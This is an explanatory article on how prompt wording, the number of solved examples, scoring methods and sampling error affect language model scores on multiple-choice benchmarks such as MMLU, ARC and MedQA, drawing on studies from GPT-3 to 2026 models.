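# How the number of examples and the wording of instructions change language model scores on multiple-choice exams

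## How a language model is given a multiple-choice exam

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes by repeating this step, one token at a time. Researchers measure what language models know largely with multiple-choice exams, because a computer can mark them. An item is one exam question with its answer options and answer key. A model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points, so a model that moves from 70% to 77% has gained 7 points, although the relative increase is 10 percent.

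A model's score on a multiple-choice exam depends not only on the model but also on the text it is given and the rule for turning its output into a mark. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tried two common set-ups on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using the same models and questions each time. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, scored 56.7% under the first set-up and 81.3% under the second. Falcon-7B, another open model, scored 40.2% under the first and 25.9% under the second. Neither set-up was a mistake, and other researchers had used both.

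### What the prompt contains

The text that goes into the model is the prompt. For a multiple-choice item it usually opens with an instruction, and it always contains the question. In most set-ups the options follow with a letter before each, and then a cue such as "Answer:" that marks the place where the letter belongs. Here is an invented item in that form:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice question with the letter
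of the correct option.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

This is a zero-shot prompt, "shot" being the field's word for a solved example. The two-shot version of the same item puts two solved questions in front of it:

```
Answer the following multiple-choice questions with the letter
of the correct option.

Question: How many sides does a hexagon have?
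A. Five
B. Six
C. Seven
D. Eight
Answer: B

Question: Which of these animals is a mammal?
A. Trout
B. Frog
C. Robin
D. Bat
Answer: D

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The examples add a pattern in which "Answer:" is followed by one capital letter and then a new question. The final question is exactly the same as before, and the examples about hexagons and bats don't help answer a question about planets. In harder exams, the examples may also convey the level of the subject or a way of working. Only experiments can show how much of their effect comes from the pattern and how much from the content.

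A template is the fixed format into which a researcher inserts each exam question. It includes the instruction and seemingly trivial details, such as whether the labels read "A." or "(A)", whether each option has its own line, and whether the cue is "Answer:" or "The correct option is". Templates differ in their instructions. The best-known exam of this kind, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) opens its prompts with only a heading, which announces multiple-choice questions "(with answers)" about the subject. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version of the exam for Latvian and for Giriama, a language of Kenya, keeps a similar heading but adds an instruction after the solved examples that the entire response must be one of the letters A to D.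 A heading suits a model that continues text, but the added instruction assumes a model that follows instructions, which not every language model does.

### Likelihood scoring

Likelihood scoring is one way to get an answer from a model without generating text. The marking program feeds in the prompt as far as "Answer:" and collects the probability of every possible next token. It takes the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer and compares it with the key. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a study of how to route questions among several models, describes this procedure for its multiple-choice items, with one pass through the model per item.

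Suppose the planet item, whose key is C, produces the made-up probabilities in the middle column below.

| Next token | Plain prompt ending in "Answer:" | Same item, at the start of a chat reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.006 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| All other tokens | 0.24 | 0.980 |

In the middle column, C has the highest probability of the four letters, so the program marks the item correct. It ignores the 0.24 that went to other tokens. In the right-hand column, the model is about to begin a sentence, probably with "The", and the four letters have a combined probability of 0.02. The program still compares them, finds that A has the highest, and marks the item wrong, although the sentence might well have ended with the correct answer, Mercury.

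In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension item, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one such item, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, put almost all its probability on the letter A and about five parts in a trillion on the five permitted numbers combined. Rescaling the probabilities of those numbers to add up to one still produced a plausible-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts distinguished successful readers from unsuccessful ones no better than chance. They improved when the researchers wrote the first words of the reply themselves, so that a number had to come next. Their safeguard is to add up the probabilities of the permitted answers before trusting the ranking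 among them. If the total is typically below one half, the model was mostly about to write something else.

The marking program can also score the text of each option instead of its letter. The probability of a string of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and programs work with the sum of the logarithms. This favours short options. An option of one token with probability 0.30 scores higher than an option of three tokens with probability 0.50 each, because 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 is 0.125. Dividing each option's summed logarithm by its number of tokens reverses the ranking, because the comparison is then between 0.30 and 0.50 per token. Biderman and colleagues list normalisation by tokens, by bytes, and by how probable the option would be without the question. Readers cannot reproduce a score if the paper does not say which method it used.

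When the option texts are scored, the prompt can leave out the options and contain only the question and the cue. Mixtral got 56.7% this way, and 81.3% when the prompt showed all the options and the letters were scored. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) argues for showing the options, partly because some questions, such as "Which of these animals is a mammal?", can hardly be answered without them, and partly because people take exams that way. The paper also explains that likelihood scoring became popular because it needs no rule for finding the answer in a reply and gives meaningful results even for models that cannot follow instructions.

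### Generate-and-parse scoring

The alternative is to send the model the prompt and let it write a reply until it stops or reaches a token limit. The program then uses a rule to extract a letter from the reply and compares that letter with the key. This is closer to how people use these systems. It also lets the model write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before its final answer, but it adds steps that can fail.

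For the reply "Mercury is closer to the Sun than A, Venus, so the answer is C," a rule that extracts the first standalone capital letter returns A, while one that extracts the last returns C. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, required the answer in a fixed machine-readable format and took the last such block in the reply, because some of their prompts led models to work through practice questions first and answer those in the same format. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how the extraction rule affects scores on arithmetic word problems, which have numerical answers. Three plausible rules, applied to the same stored replies from one model, gave scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%.

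The limit on reply length matters as much. The same model scored 0.08% on the same problems with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024, because the short cap cut off every reply before the answer.

Some replies contain no answer that any rule can extract. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* counts them as wrong on the one task where its models write out their answers, and Preet and colleagues do so after three failed attempts. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading instruction, tries six patterns, passes whatever is left to another language model, and drops any item that still yields no letter. The choice can change a score by several points. If a model answers 750 of 1,000 items correctly and 40 replies are unreadable, counting those replies as wrong gives 75.0%, while dropping them gives 750 out of 960, or 78.1%. Counting them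 as wrong measures both knowledge and adherence to the format, which may be appropriate for comparing prompts, provided that the paper states it.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models respond to prompts differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family that includes all three. Olmo 3 Base is a base model, which its developers trained to continue text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage. They trained it further on requests and good replies to make Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned model meant to give short, direct answers. They also used the base model to make Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, without being asked to.

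A base model treats an instruction as just more text to continue, so solved examples can guide it in ways that an instruction cannot. Likelihood scoring suits such a model because it has never learned to reply. Even so, the layout of a question can make it fail. Biderman and colleagues gave the base model GPT-NeoX-20B a simpler set of science questions, ARC-Easy, without examples. It scored 72.4% when they compared the probabilities of the option texts and 26.5% when it had to produce a letter from a list, which is about what guessing among four options would yield. The model evidently knew many of the answers, and after inspecting what it wrote, they attributed the low score to a failure to follow the format.

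Instruction-tuned models expect their input in a particular wrapping, the chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from a company that distributes open models, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where a user's message begins and ends and where the reply starts. Without the marker that opens the reply, a model may carry on writing the user's message. The markers vary even between models built on the same base, and the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. For an exam this has three consequences:

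- The place where the answer is expected moves. It is no longer the token after "Answer:" but the first token of the reply, where an instruction-tuned model may prefer a polite opening. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter that ranks highest at that point with the answer that the model goes on to write, found that the two may disagree, and warned against relying on the first token alone.
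- The examples change form. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*, the guide to the testing program that Biderman and colleagues maintain, the program by default turns each solved example into a question from the user and a one-letter reply from the model. A two-shot prompt then looks like a conversation in which the model has already answered twice in the desired style.
- Likelihood scoring may be impossible. The harness does not support it through interfaces that accept only chat messages, and many commercial providers withhold the probabilities anyway. Published scores for closed models therefore often come from generate-and-parse scoring.

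Reasoning models write most of their output before the answer, so a token limit can cut them off before they give one. When Verma capped one at 256 tokens, the reasoning used them all, no answer appeared, and accuracy was 8.4%. Supplying the first words of the visible reply helps other models produce a letter, but according to Hugging Face it closes a reasoning model's reasoning section before it begins. Prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking also help reasoning models less. Preet and colleagues found that such prompts raised scores by about four to five points in models not set to reason. In models set to reason, they found no prompting technique that gave reliably different scores from a direct question.

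### How much of a score is chance

An exam is a limited number of questions out of the many that its authors could have written. A different selection would have given a slightly different score, and this sampling error is present even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment. If the accuracy is p, written as a fraction, and the exam has n independent items, the standard error is

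SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. An interval built in this way contains the accuracy over the whole imagined stock of questions about 95 times in 100.

GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of graduate science questions, has 198 items. For a score of 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21. Dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0326, or 3.26 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 6.4 points.

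| Items | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 70% | 3.26 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 75% | 1.37 points | 2.7 points |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 75% | 0.37 points | 0.7 points |

Hendrycks and colleagues reported 14,079 questions in the MMLU test set, while the version in common use has 14,042, but the margin of error is almost the same. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

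The standard error formula assumes that items are independent. When several questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss them all, so the exam has fewer independent items than questions. Miller found that correcting for this tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage and raised it by about 10 percent on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading exam with only a few per passage.

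Scores also vary between runs because models usually pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions were selected. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repetitions cuts it by more than two thirds.

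### Two prompts on the same items

Suppose that a researcher tries two instructions on the same 1,000 items and gets 75.0% and 77.0%. Each score has a margin of about 2.7 points, so the difference looks like nothing. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, the difference would be 2.0 points give or take 3.7, and that would be the end of it. But the questions were the same, and the researcher can count what happened to each of them:

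| | Right under prompt 2 | Wrong under prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under prompt 1** | 720 | 30 lost |
| **Wrong under prompt 1** | 50 gained | 200 |

The two prompts gave the same result on 920 items, so only the other 80 help show which prompt is better. Prompt 2 did better on 50 of those and worse on 30. McNemar's test treats each of the 80 as a coin toss, as it would be if neither prompt were better, and 80 tosses produce a split at least this uneven about 3 percent of the time. The matching interval for the difference is 2.0 ± 1.7 points, which just excludes zero and is less than half as wide as the unpaired interval.

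The totals alone could not have shown this. If prompt 2 had gained 180 items and lost 160, the scores would still be 75.0% and 77.0%, but a split at least that uneven occurs by chance about 30 percent of the time. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the two accuracies. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, in which a new method fixes 8 that the old one got wrong and breaks 1 that it got right. Only those 9 problems count in the comparison, and 9 fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 20/512, or about 4 percent.

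Pairing helps because items that are hard under one prompt tend to be hard under the other. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large when the two sets of answers mostly agree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired formula. The saving is probably larger for two wordings given to the same model, since their answers should agree more than those of two different models, but this is an inference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally because it requires no additional data.

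A paired test does not settle every comparison. Kotawala cites two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 items, where an approximate version of McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so only the first falls below the customary 5 percent threshold. Trying many prompts can also produce false positives, because if twenty alternatives are all exactly as good as the original, one of them will on average pass a 5 percent test. *FutureBench* (2026), which compared four prompts on the same 902 items with paired tests, labels those comparisons exploratory for a similar reason. For its largest effects, the probability was below 0.001 in all five models, which is much harder to explain by the number of prompts tried.

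### What the experiments vary

Researchers who study prompts on multiple-choice exams change four things, whose effects are easy to confuse. The first is the number of examples, written as zero-shot, five-shot and so on. The second is the choice and order of the examples, which can change while the number stays the same, since five solved questions can appear in 120 different orders. The third is the wording of the instruction, which ranges from a bare heading to a request to think step by step. The fourth is the prompt's layout and the scoring method, grouped together because the layout determines where the answer appears in the text and the scoring method must match that position.

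These elements are hard to separate in an experiment. Going from no examples to five also shows the model the layout five times, so accuracy may rise only because the marking program can now read the replies. Asking for reasoning before the answer means the letter can no longer be read from the first token, so a new instruction can require a different scoring method. Verma advises treating an MMLU score as a result of the whole combination, including the position of the scored token and the version of the testing software, and changing only the element under study.

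## GPT-3, MMLU and the custom of five examples

Before 2020, researchers who wanted a language model to take an exam usually fine-tuned it first, training it further on thousands of solved questions of the same kind. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the solved questions into the prompt instead, without further training. They used OpenAI's GPT-3, which came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens it could read at once, usually between 10 and 100.

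### GPT-3's scores by number of examples

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew examples at random from the exam's training questions. Their multiple-choice prompts did not list the options. The program scored the option texts instead, averaged per token. On ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE it divided each option's probability by the probability of the same text after a bare "Answer:", because that had worked better on practice questions. The largest GPT-3 scored as follows, in percent:

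| Exam | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 (20 examples) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 (50) |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 (50) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 (100) |
| RACE-h (high-school reading) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 (10) |

Only the OpenBookQA score changed much with the number of examples. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-3 with fifty examples scored 0.1 points higher than with none and 1.7 points lower than with one. The exam has 1,172 questions, so each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, and the three can't be told apart without the item-by-item results. Brown and colleagues wrote that more examples were usually, but not always, better. Where an exam had separate practice questions, they tried a few numbers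 of examples on those and used the best one for the test, so the number in the last column is a tuned setting.

The rising curves that made few-shot prompting famous came from elsewhere in the paper. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, the overall score rose with model size and with the number of examples, up to 32 per task. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model. The answer format probably accounts for part of the contrast with the exams in the table. Several SuperGLUE tasks require a fixed word as the answer, such as "yes" or "no", and the examples show the model which words to use. On the exams, the model rates ordinary sentences, which it can do without learning an answer convention.

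### How Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU later in 2020 and meant it to be hard for models like GPT-3. Graduate and undergraduate students collected nearly 16,000 questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. Non-specialists recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, based partly on the results of real test-takers and partly on educated guesses.

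Hendrycks and colleagues split the questions into three sets. Each of the 57 subjects has five development questions, which serve as the examples. Another 1,540 questions across all subjects are for tuning settings, and the remaining 14,079, at least 100 per subject, are the test. Every test question in a subject follows the same five solved questions, under a one-line heading that names the subject. Answers are scored by the likelihood the model gives each of the four letters.

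Brown and colleagues had drawn their examples at random, so their scores averaged over many selections. Fixing the five examples lets two laboratories give two models exactly the same text, but an MMLU score then depends on one selection per subject. If the five questions on jurisprudence happen to be unusually helpful or misleading, readers cannot tell from the published score.

The largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% with no examples and 43.9% with five, and its accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples increased. This gain of about 6 points is far larger than the sampling error on an exam of this size, but Hendrycks and colleagues described the zero-shot score as only somewhat lower. They found the effect of model size more striking. The three smaller GPT-3 models they tested, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0% with examples. Guessing yields 25%, so the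 examples gave these models no measurable benefit.

Scores on individual subjects are less reliable than the average. On a subject with 100 test questions, a score near 50% has a margin of about 10 points either way. GPT-3 clearly did better on its best subject, US foreign policy (69%), than on its worst, college chemistry (26%), but most subjects ranked next to each other could swap places by chance.

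Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on several question-answering datasets. Its largest version had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and scored 48.9% with no examples in the prompt. It had learned in training how such questions work, which is roughly what the five examples were supposed to convey to GPT-3. UnifiedQA was also more sensitive to layout: removing the end marker from its input lowered its score by several points, whereas GPT-3 often scored about the same under different question formats.

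Because the five examples come with the exam, "five-shot" became the usual way to quote an MMLU score, but scores with that label can be produced in quite different ways. Mai and Liang (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standardised prompts in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They wrote that model developers frequently produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways, so they ran the models themselves and published every raw prompt and prediction.

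### What solved examples give a base model

On the web, the text after "Answer:" might be "C", "(C)", "Mercury" or "see page 212". After five solved questions, a base model is very likely to continue with a single capital letter from A to D. The examples also indicate that the text is a list of exam questions on one subject at one level.

Brown and colleagues found that examples helped outside multiple choice, on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Without examples GPT-3 scored 76.2%, partly because nothing in the passage signals that exactly one word should follow, and a longer continuation may also be good English. When Brown and colleagues added solved examples in fill-in-the-blank form, accuracy rose to 86.4%. The examples presumably taught GPT-3 no new words but showed it that the answer should be a single word.

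This explanation is incomplete for MMLU. Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters, so if the examples raised all four in equal proportion, the highest letter would stay the highest and the score would not change. GPT-3's extra 6 points must therefore come from questions where the examples changed which letter ranked highest. A plausible account is that without examples the ranking partly reflects which letter tends to follow "Answer:" in general, and that the examples strengthen the link between each letter and the option printed beside it. GPT-NeoX-20B's near-chance score on lettered ARC-Easy questions fits this, since the same model did well when Biderman and colleagues scored the text of the options instead.

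If the examples mainly convey a format, it should matter little whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 12 models, 26 datasets (10 of them multiple choice) and 16 examples per prompt. In one condition, they replaced each example's correct answer with a random choice from the permitted answers. Accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points and usually stayed well above the score with no examples.

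They then altered other parts of the examples. Most of the benefit disappeared when the answers in classification tasks were random English words from outside the permitted set. Accuracy also tended to fall when they replaced the example questions with unrelated sentences from another source. Examples with only questions or only answers were about as useful as no examples, or worse. So the models used the range of possible answers, the style of the questions and the question-and-answer format, but made little use of which answer went with which question.

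People who quote this result tend to leave out its limits. A random label is right one time in four on a four-option question and half the time on a yes-or-no one, so the corrupted examples still contained some correct ones. Larger models also make more use of the answers. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, altered the labels and found that larger models could learn the new rule from the examples, which they could not have done if they ignored the answers. A wrong answer in an exam prompt's examples may therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

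### Frequent and recent answers

Examples can also push a model towards particular answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied this in GPT-3 and its predecessor GPT-2, mostly on tasks where the model assigns a label to a text. They found three kinds of pull:

- The models favoured labels that occurred often among the examples.
- They favoured labels near the end of the prompt, so the order of the examples mattered as well as their content.
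- They favoured answers that are common words in general, whatever the examples contained.

The models' bias towards frequent labels explains why accuracy often fell when the team went from no examples to one. With a single example, the models tended to repeat its label.

Some pull toward repeated or recent answer letters is unavoidable in MMLU's format. With five examples and four answer letters, at least one letter must appear more than once, and the fifth example's letter comes just before every test question in the subject. Eight examples would allow each letter to appear twice.

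The correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed is to measure the pull and divide it out. They keep the prompt, examples included, and put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the test question would go. Any preference among the answers is then due to the prompt alone. Write p₀(y) for the probability of answer y after the meaningless input and p(y) for its probability after the real question. The corrected choice is the answer with the largest ratio

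p(y) / p₀(y)

Here is how that would work for exam letters, with invented numbers, in a prompt whose examples happen to favour C:

| Letter | After "N/A", p₀ | After the real question, p | Ratio p / p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.22 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

Without the correction, the program would choose C. But C was even more probable when there was no question, so the question made C less likely. The question made only A more likely, so the program chooses A after the correction. Zhao and colleagues report gains of up to 30 percentage points from this procedure and less variation between prompts. It needs no additional labelled data and only one more pass through the model per prompt, since p₀ is the same for every question that follows the same examples.

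Brown and colleagues had used a closely related method, dividing an option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:". This corrected for how common a phrase is in general. *Calibrate Before Use* takes its divisor from the full prompt, so it also corrects for any bias the examples add. Both methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Altered examples in 2026

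Findings about GPT-3 may not hold for current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-ran 50 widely cited results about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 22 of the results as expired and 17 as weakened. Most of the expired results described errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters. Findings about how models use examples also need to be re-tested on newer models.

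In May 2026, Qiu, Peng and colleagues reversed the design of Min and colleagues in an experiment reported in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They altered the questions in the examples and kept the answers correct. One of their tests was ProverQA, a set of logic puzzles at three levels of difficulty. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, followed by a statement that the model must judge true, false or uncertain, as options A, B and C. Each prompt included eight solved puzzles with written reasoning and final answers.

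To alter an example, the researchers inserted distracting facts and shuffled the order of the premises. If the original contained "Alice is a famous musician", the altered version might add that Bob is one too. The reasoning and the answer remained word for word the same, and both were still correct. The instruction, the order of the examples and the puzzle to be solved did not change either. The team altered none, two, four, six or all eight of the examples and averaged five runs for each case. All the models were instruction-tuned, and for Qwen3.5, which can reason at length before answering, they switched that mode off where the software allowed. Accuracies are in percent:

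| Model | Level | No examples | Eight intact | Eight altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 71.0 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medium | 57.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hard | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Hard | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hard | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

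On the easy puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B gained about 9 points from eight examples. Altering all eight raised the score by another 0.4 points, far less than the standard deviation between runs, which was over 3 points in both conditions. This does not show that the content of the examples is irrelevant, because the alteration was light. By the researchers' measure, the original and altered easy puzzles shared 94% of their distinct words and punctuation marks. Every altered example also kept its worked reasoning, output format and correct answer, so a model could learn nearly as much from it as from the original.

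The results were different on the hard puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.9 points when all eight examples were altered. Qiu and colleagues report this as a 10.2% drop, relative to its score of 57.8 with unaltered examples. The model ended 1.1 points below its score with no examples, a gap too small to count as harm given the variation between runs. Qwen2.5-14B lost 6.9 points but still scored 11 points higher than it did with no examples. On these puzzles, altering the examples mostly reduced their benefit, and the larger recent models lost less than 2 points.

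In another of their tests, which asked whether a film review was positive or negative, correct examples sharply lowered scores. This time the researchers altered the 32 examples in the prompt so that their meaning reversed, turning "I can say" into "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with no examples, 100.0% with intact ones and 56.9% when all 32 were altered. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.9% with intact examples to 66.0% with altered ones. As a control, the team replaced the reviews in the examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east". Llama-2-7B then scored 85.6% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1%, so irrelevant examples did much less harm than the altered reviews, which were relevant and correctly labelled.

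Qiu and colleagues conclude that a correct example is not always useful, and that altered examples do the most harm with smaller models, harder tasks and larger shares of altered examples. They suggest that a model infers from the examples both the task and what its inputs look like. If all the examples contain a reversal, a small model may start to reverse sentences that have none. To check this, they applied the same alteration to the test sentences. Llama-2-7B got 48.0% of the altered sentences right with intact examples and 88.7% with altered ones. Most of the other models also improved when examples and test sentences matched, but two of the smallest, Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B, got worse. The researchers call their explanation an abstraction and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

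Their results also suggest that the most recent examples don't always influence a model most. When 28 of the 32 film reviews were altered, Llama-2-7B did worst with the altered ones nearest the question, as *Calibrate Before Use* would predict, but Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them at the beginning.

### Instruction-tuned models and examples

Hendrycks and colleagues' result for UnifiedQA suggested that training on questions and answers might make examples unnecessary. Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026), in *FEWMMBENCH*, tested a similar idea on questions about images. They tested 26 open models of up to 9 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned, on nine kinds of task, from counting objects to reasoning about time. Each question had two to four options, and each model answered without examples, with random examples, with examples similar to the question, and with examples that included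 a chain of thought.

The instruction-tuned models did well without examples. Adding more examples helped little and sometimes made them worse, and choosing similar examples helped only a little. Adding reasoning to the examples often lowered accuracy, but this result is somewhat doubtful because a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, wrote the reasoning. When it gave a wrong answer, the researchers supplied the right one and had it write a new justification. They filtered the results automatically and had people check a subset, but a justification written to fit a known answer may be a poor example of how to find that answer.

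The logic puzzles show that examples can still help instruction-tuned models. Every model that Qiu and colleagues used was instruction-tuned, and eight examples raised Gemma-4-4B from 65.5% to 85.2% on the medium puzzles and Qwen2.5-14B by 18 points on the hard ones. The puzzles are an unusual task with a prescribed form of proof, which the examples show in full. Most exam questions in *FEWMMBENCH* and MMLU have a familiar form, so an instruction-tuned model has less to learn from seeing one solved. A model can also be too good at the task for examples to help much. Gemma-4-31B, which got 87.3% of the hard puzzles right without examples, scored 1.4 points lower with eight intact ones.

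### MMLU's scores and answer keys in late 2026

GPT-3's 43.9% was once near the top of the MMLU table. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, describes the exam in November 2026 as saturated, with frontier models scoring above 88%, about where Hendrycks and colleagues had placed human experts. The exam now separates leading models poorly, and changing the prompt can raise their scores only a little.

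Errors in the exam account for part of the remaining gap. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors ranging from transcription mistakes, where the source gives B and MMLU lists C, to questions that lack the context needed to answer them. Fourteen experts re-examined 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The corrected set is called MMLU-Redux. Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max leads LLM Stats' *MMLU-Redux* leaderboard of 47 models with 95.0%.

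The newest count of wrong MMLU answer keys comes from a preprint of December 1, 2026 by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU items to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all twelve gave the same answer and the key gave another. MMLU-Redux had already covered 34 of these. Yue and Vance found a wrong key in 29 of the other 35 and could not settle the remaining six. The key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

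One of the items is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. In MMLU's answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

The 63 wrong keys found by this method are a minimum. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 items, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those, so the method missed 51, or 60%. The 85 known errors and 29 new ones make at least 114 wrong keys, or 2.1% of the items. If the method catches 40% of all wrong keys, as it did among the known ones, the total is about 160, or 3%. A model that answered every question correctly would then score around 97% against the original keys.

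Correcting the keys for the 61 items on which the shared answer was right would raise all twelve models Yue and Vance tested by the same 1.1 points and leave their order unchanged. Yue and Vance argue that such errors weaken comparisons between models, but these 61 cannot do so for these twelve. Only errors on items where the models disagree could change the order, and a search for unanimous answers misses those.

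## Medical licensing questions from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Researchers have tested most of the major language models since 2022 on MedQA, a set of medical questions, so the effect of examples can be compared across generations. Its US part imitates the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the country. A typical question describes a patient in over a hundred words and asks for the diagnosis or the next treatment. The usual version has 1,273 test questions with four options each. Candidates need about 60% to pass, and experts score about 87%.

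### Direct answers, reasoning and examples in GPT-3.5

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 series with 175 billion parameters each. Codex had learned from text and code, and InstructGPT was its instruction-tuned version. With a direct prompt, the model gave its answer at once. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model first continued the words "Let's think step by step", and the researchers then added "Therefore, among A through D, the answer is" and read the letter that followed. The five-shot versions put five solved questions first, with human-written explanations where the prompt asked for reasoning. Their preprint, *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (2022), gives these MedQA scores for Codex:

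| Prompt | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| Chain of thought | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Chain of thought, majority vote of 100 replies | not reported | 60.2% |

Examples added 4.1 points to the direct score. The margin of error for a difference between two separate scores of this size is 3.9 points, so the gain is probably real, but it barely exceeds that margin. Asking for reasoning changed the score by less than half a point either way. The 100-reply vote added another 4 points and put Codex 0.2 points above the pass mark, a gap far smaller than the sampling error.

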